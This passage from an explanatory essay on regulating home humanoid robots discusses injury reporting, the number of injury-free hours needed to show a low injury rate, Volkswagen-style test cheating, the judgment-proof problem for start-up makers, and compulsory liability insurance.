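| Hours or miles of use | Not required | Not required | Not required |

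The CPSC's deadline is the shortest of those set in hours, but a company must first decide that it has something to report. Peloton began receiving reports in late 2018 of people being pulled under the back of its Tread+ treadmill. By the time it told the CPSC in March 2021, it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects pulled under the machine, including the death of a child. It paid a $19 million penalty, partly for the delay. A rule like NHTSA's, which requires a report of every serious injury whether or not the maker sees a defect, would have made it harder for Peloton to wait.

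### How long it takes to show that a robot is safe

Even honest reports of injuries and hours say little about a new robot, because serious injuries are rare. If they happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

exp(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the true injury rate is below λ, a maker needs enough injury-free hours, T, that a robot with rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of completing them without hurting anyone. This requires λT to be at least ln 20, or about 3. If λ is one injury per million hours, T is about 3 million hours. The table assumes that each robot works two hours a day.

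| Rate the maker wants to rule out | Injury-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 robots | Time with 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 injuries per million hours | 600,000 | 300 days | 30 days |
| 1 injury per million hours | 3 million | about 4 years | 150 days |
| 1 injury a year per 10,000 robots | about 22 million | 30 years | 3 years |

One injury per million hours is not very safe. At that rate, one robot in about 1,370 seriously hurts someone each year, which at $2 million per injury comes to $1,460 of harm per robot per year. The hypothetical robot in the earlier examples causes $200 of harm a year, which corresponds to the injury rate in the last row of the table. A start-up with 1,000 of these robots would need 30 years to show that their injury rate was no higher than that, and none of the original robots would last that long.

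A good robot can also fail the test through bad luck. The invented robot is roughly seven times safer than the test requires, but it has about a one in three chance of seriously injuring someone in its first 3 million hours. After one injury, its maker would need about 4.7 million hours in total to reach the same confidence. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation found the same difficulty with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), they calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

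Software updates make it even harder to show that a robot rarely injures people. If a maker with 10,000 robots updates their software every month, each version runs for only about 600,000 hours in total, enough to rule out a rate of five injuries per million hours but not a rate of one. Hours under the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but much weaker evidence if the update made the arms faster than if it only changed the robot's voice.

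Combining data from several makers is of limited help because their robots come in many designs and few of them work in homes. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. At two hours a day, that many robots would reach 3 million hours in 18 days, but an injury-free month in a factory is weak evidence that a robot can safely carry soup past a toddler.

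Makers can detect changes in common events sooner than changes in rare ones. Suppose a robot bumps into someone harder than its design allows once every 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have about 60 such bumps a month, so if an update halved the rate, the maker would probably notice within a month or two. But bumps and serious injuries may have different causes. Softer padding could halve the number of hard bumps without making the robot any less likely to spill boiling water.

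Aviation authorities avoid waiting a billion hours by asking manufacturers to calculate the risk from each part's failure rate and backups. This works well for hydraulic pumps but would work less well for a home robot that misjudges what it sees, because an accident can happen without any part failing, as Leveson pointed out. Regulators therefore can't wait for injury data before they allow a new robot into homes, and for the first few years they have to rely mainly on tests and design rules.

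### Passing the test without being safe

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned the wide enthusiasm for rules that require particular results in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017). Such rules let companies find the cheapest way to reach a goal, but he argued that they work only as well as the regulator can define and measure that goal. A company may improve its score without serving the rule's purpose. Such rules can also be harder to follow, particularly for small companies that would rather know exactly what to do.

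Volkswagen's is the best-known case of cheating on such a measure. American law limited the nitrogen oxides a diesel car could emit and left the choice of technology to the carmaker. Regulators checked compliance in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. By the time American regulators exposed the scheme in September 2015, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

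The Volkswagen case can also be used to answer Coglianese, because measuring results exposed the company. Researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on real roads and found that they polluted far more than in the laboratory. The laboratory test failed because the cars' software could recognise it. Rules about procedure would not obviously have worked better, since a company willing to write that software could also falsify a risk assessment. The EU has since added emissions tests on the road.

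A home robot could behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to. If engineers keep adjusting its software until it stops in time for one dummy in one kitchen, it may learn to avoid that dummy better than it avoids children. Testers can make this less likely by varying the rooms and dummies and by buying robots from ordinary shops. They could also borrow robots that have spent a year in people's homes, which would show whether an update or a worn brake had made them worse.

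A test can also leave out the people most at risk. American rules once required air bags to protect an average-sized man who wasn't wearing a seat belt, so carmakers fitted bags that inflated with great force. Air bags saved thousands of lives, but they killed nearly 300 people in low-speed crashes from 1990 to 2008, many of them children and small adults. If a limit on home robots applied only to the average injury rate, a maker could meet it with a robot that was very safe around adults but dangerous around babies. Reporting injuries by age would help, though splitting the data would mean waiting even longer for a firm conclusion.

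Injury counts from real homes are hard to fake with software, but a maker can hide injuries by settling quietly or blaming the owner. Regulators therefore need a source that the maker doesn't control. The CPSC already collects records of injuries involving consumer products from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments. If those hospitals saw one in fifty of these injuries, their records would probably include none of the injuries from a robot that hurt ten people, but they would provide an independent check once robots were common.

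Coglianese's point about small companies is easier to answer, because a regulator can set a goal and also publish one accepted way of reaching it. The Machinery Regulation, for example, lets makers show that they meet its requirements by following approved standards. A start-up could follow the standard, while a company with a better idea could prove that its own design was as safe. For humanoids, though, the option of following a standard is of little use until the standards exist.

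### Makers that can't pay for the harm

All these measures depend on the maker having money to lose when the results come in. Steven Shavell analysed what happens when it doesn't in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company has little reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for, a problem that also arises with liability claims against start-ups. It may also sell too many of its dangerous products and buy too little insurance, because its premiums would cover losses that otherwise fall on other people.

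Suppose a start-up with $5 million is about to send an update to its robots. The update has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would injure ten people, at a cost of $20 million. Another round of testing would cost $1.2 million and cut the chance to 2%. The testing prevents $1.6 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the start-up can't lose more than $5 million, so testing saves it at most $400,000, and it sends the update without the extra tests. A company with $100 million would do the testing, because it could lose the full $20 million.

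If the start-up had to carry $20 million of insurance, a fair premium would be about $2 million without the testing and $400,000 with it. The start-up would save $1.6 million in premiums by spending $1.2 million on testing, and victims would be sure of payment. This works only if the insurer can check whether the testing happened. If the insurer charges every maker the same premium, the start-up saves nothing by testing and no longer risks its own $5 million. Shavell recognises this problem, which an insurer can reduce by inspecting makers or making them pay the first part of each claim.

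Setting the premium by a maker's record avoids the need for inspection, but new makers have almost no record. If 1,000 of the hypothetical robots work for a year, there is a 90% chance that they seriously injure nobody. If they were five times as dangerous, the chance would still be 61%. An insurer would therefore learn very little about how dangerous the robots are from a first year without a serious injury.

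Insurers would therefore have to base their first premiums on the robot's design. Fire insurers faced a similar problem in the 1890s and funded UL's predecessor to find out which electrical equipment was likely to burn down a building. An insurer could similarly charge a maker less if its humanoid passed UL 3300 or had an independently tested braking system, then give more weight to the robot's injury record as it accumulated operating hours. The maker's premium would reflect the expected results of its design years before anyone could measure the actual ones.

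Compulsory insurance could also keep good robots off the market. If insurers can't estimate the risk, they may refuse cover or charge so much that only large companies can afford it. A government could set a low minimum level of cover and raise it as more robots enter homes, but then the first victims might not receive full compensation. A start-up that can't find insurance at a reasonable price could begin with a few dozen supervised robots, which would limit the harm and give insurers working robots to inspect.

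The insurance would also have to outlast the company. Ordinary liability policies often cover only claims made while the policyholder keeps paying premiums, and a bankrupt maker stops paying while its robots are still in people's homes. To keep those robots insured, the law could require makers to pay for each robot's cover when they sell it. For the invented robot, ten years of cover would cost about $2,000 before the insurer's expenses, or a tenth of NEO's price.
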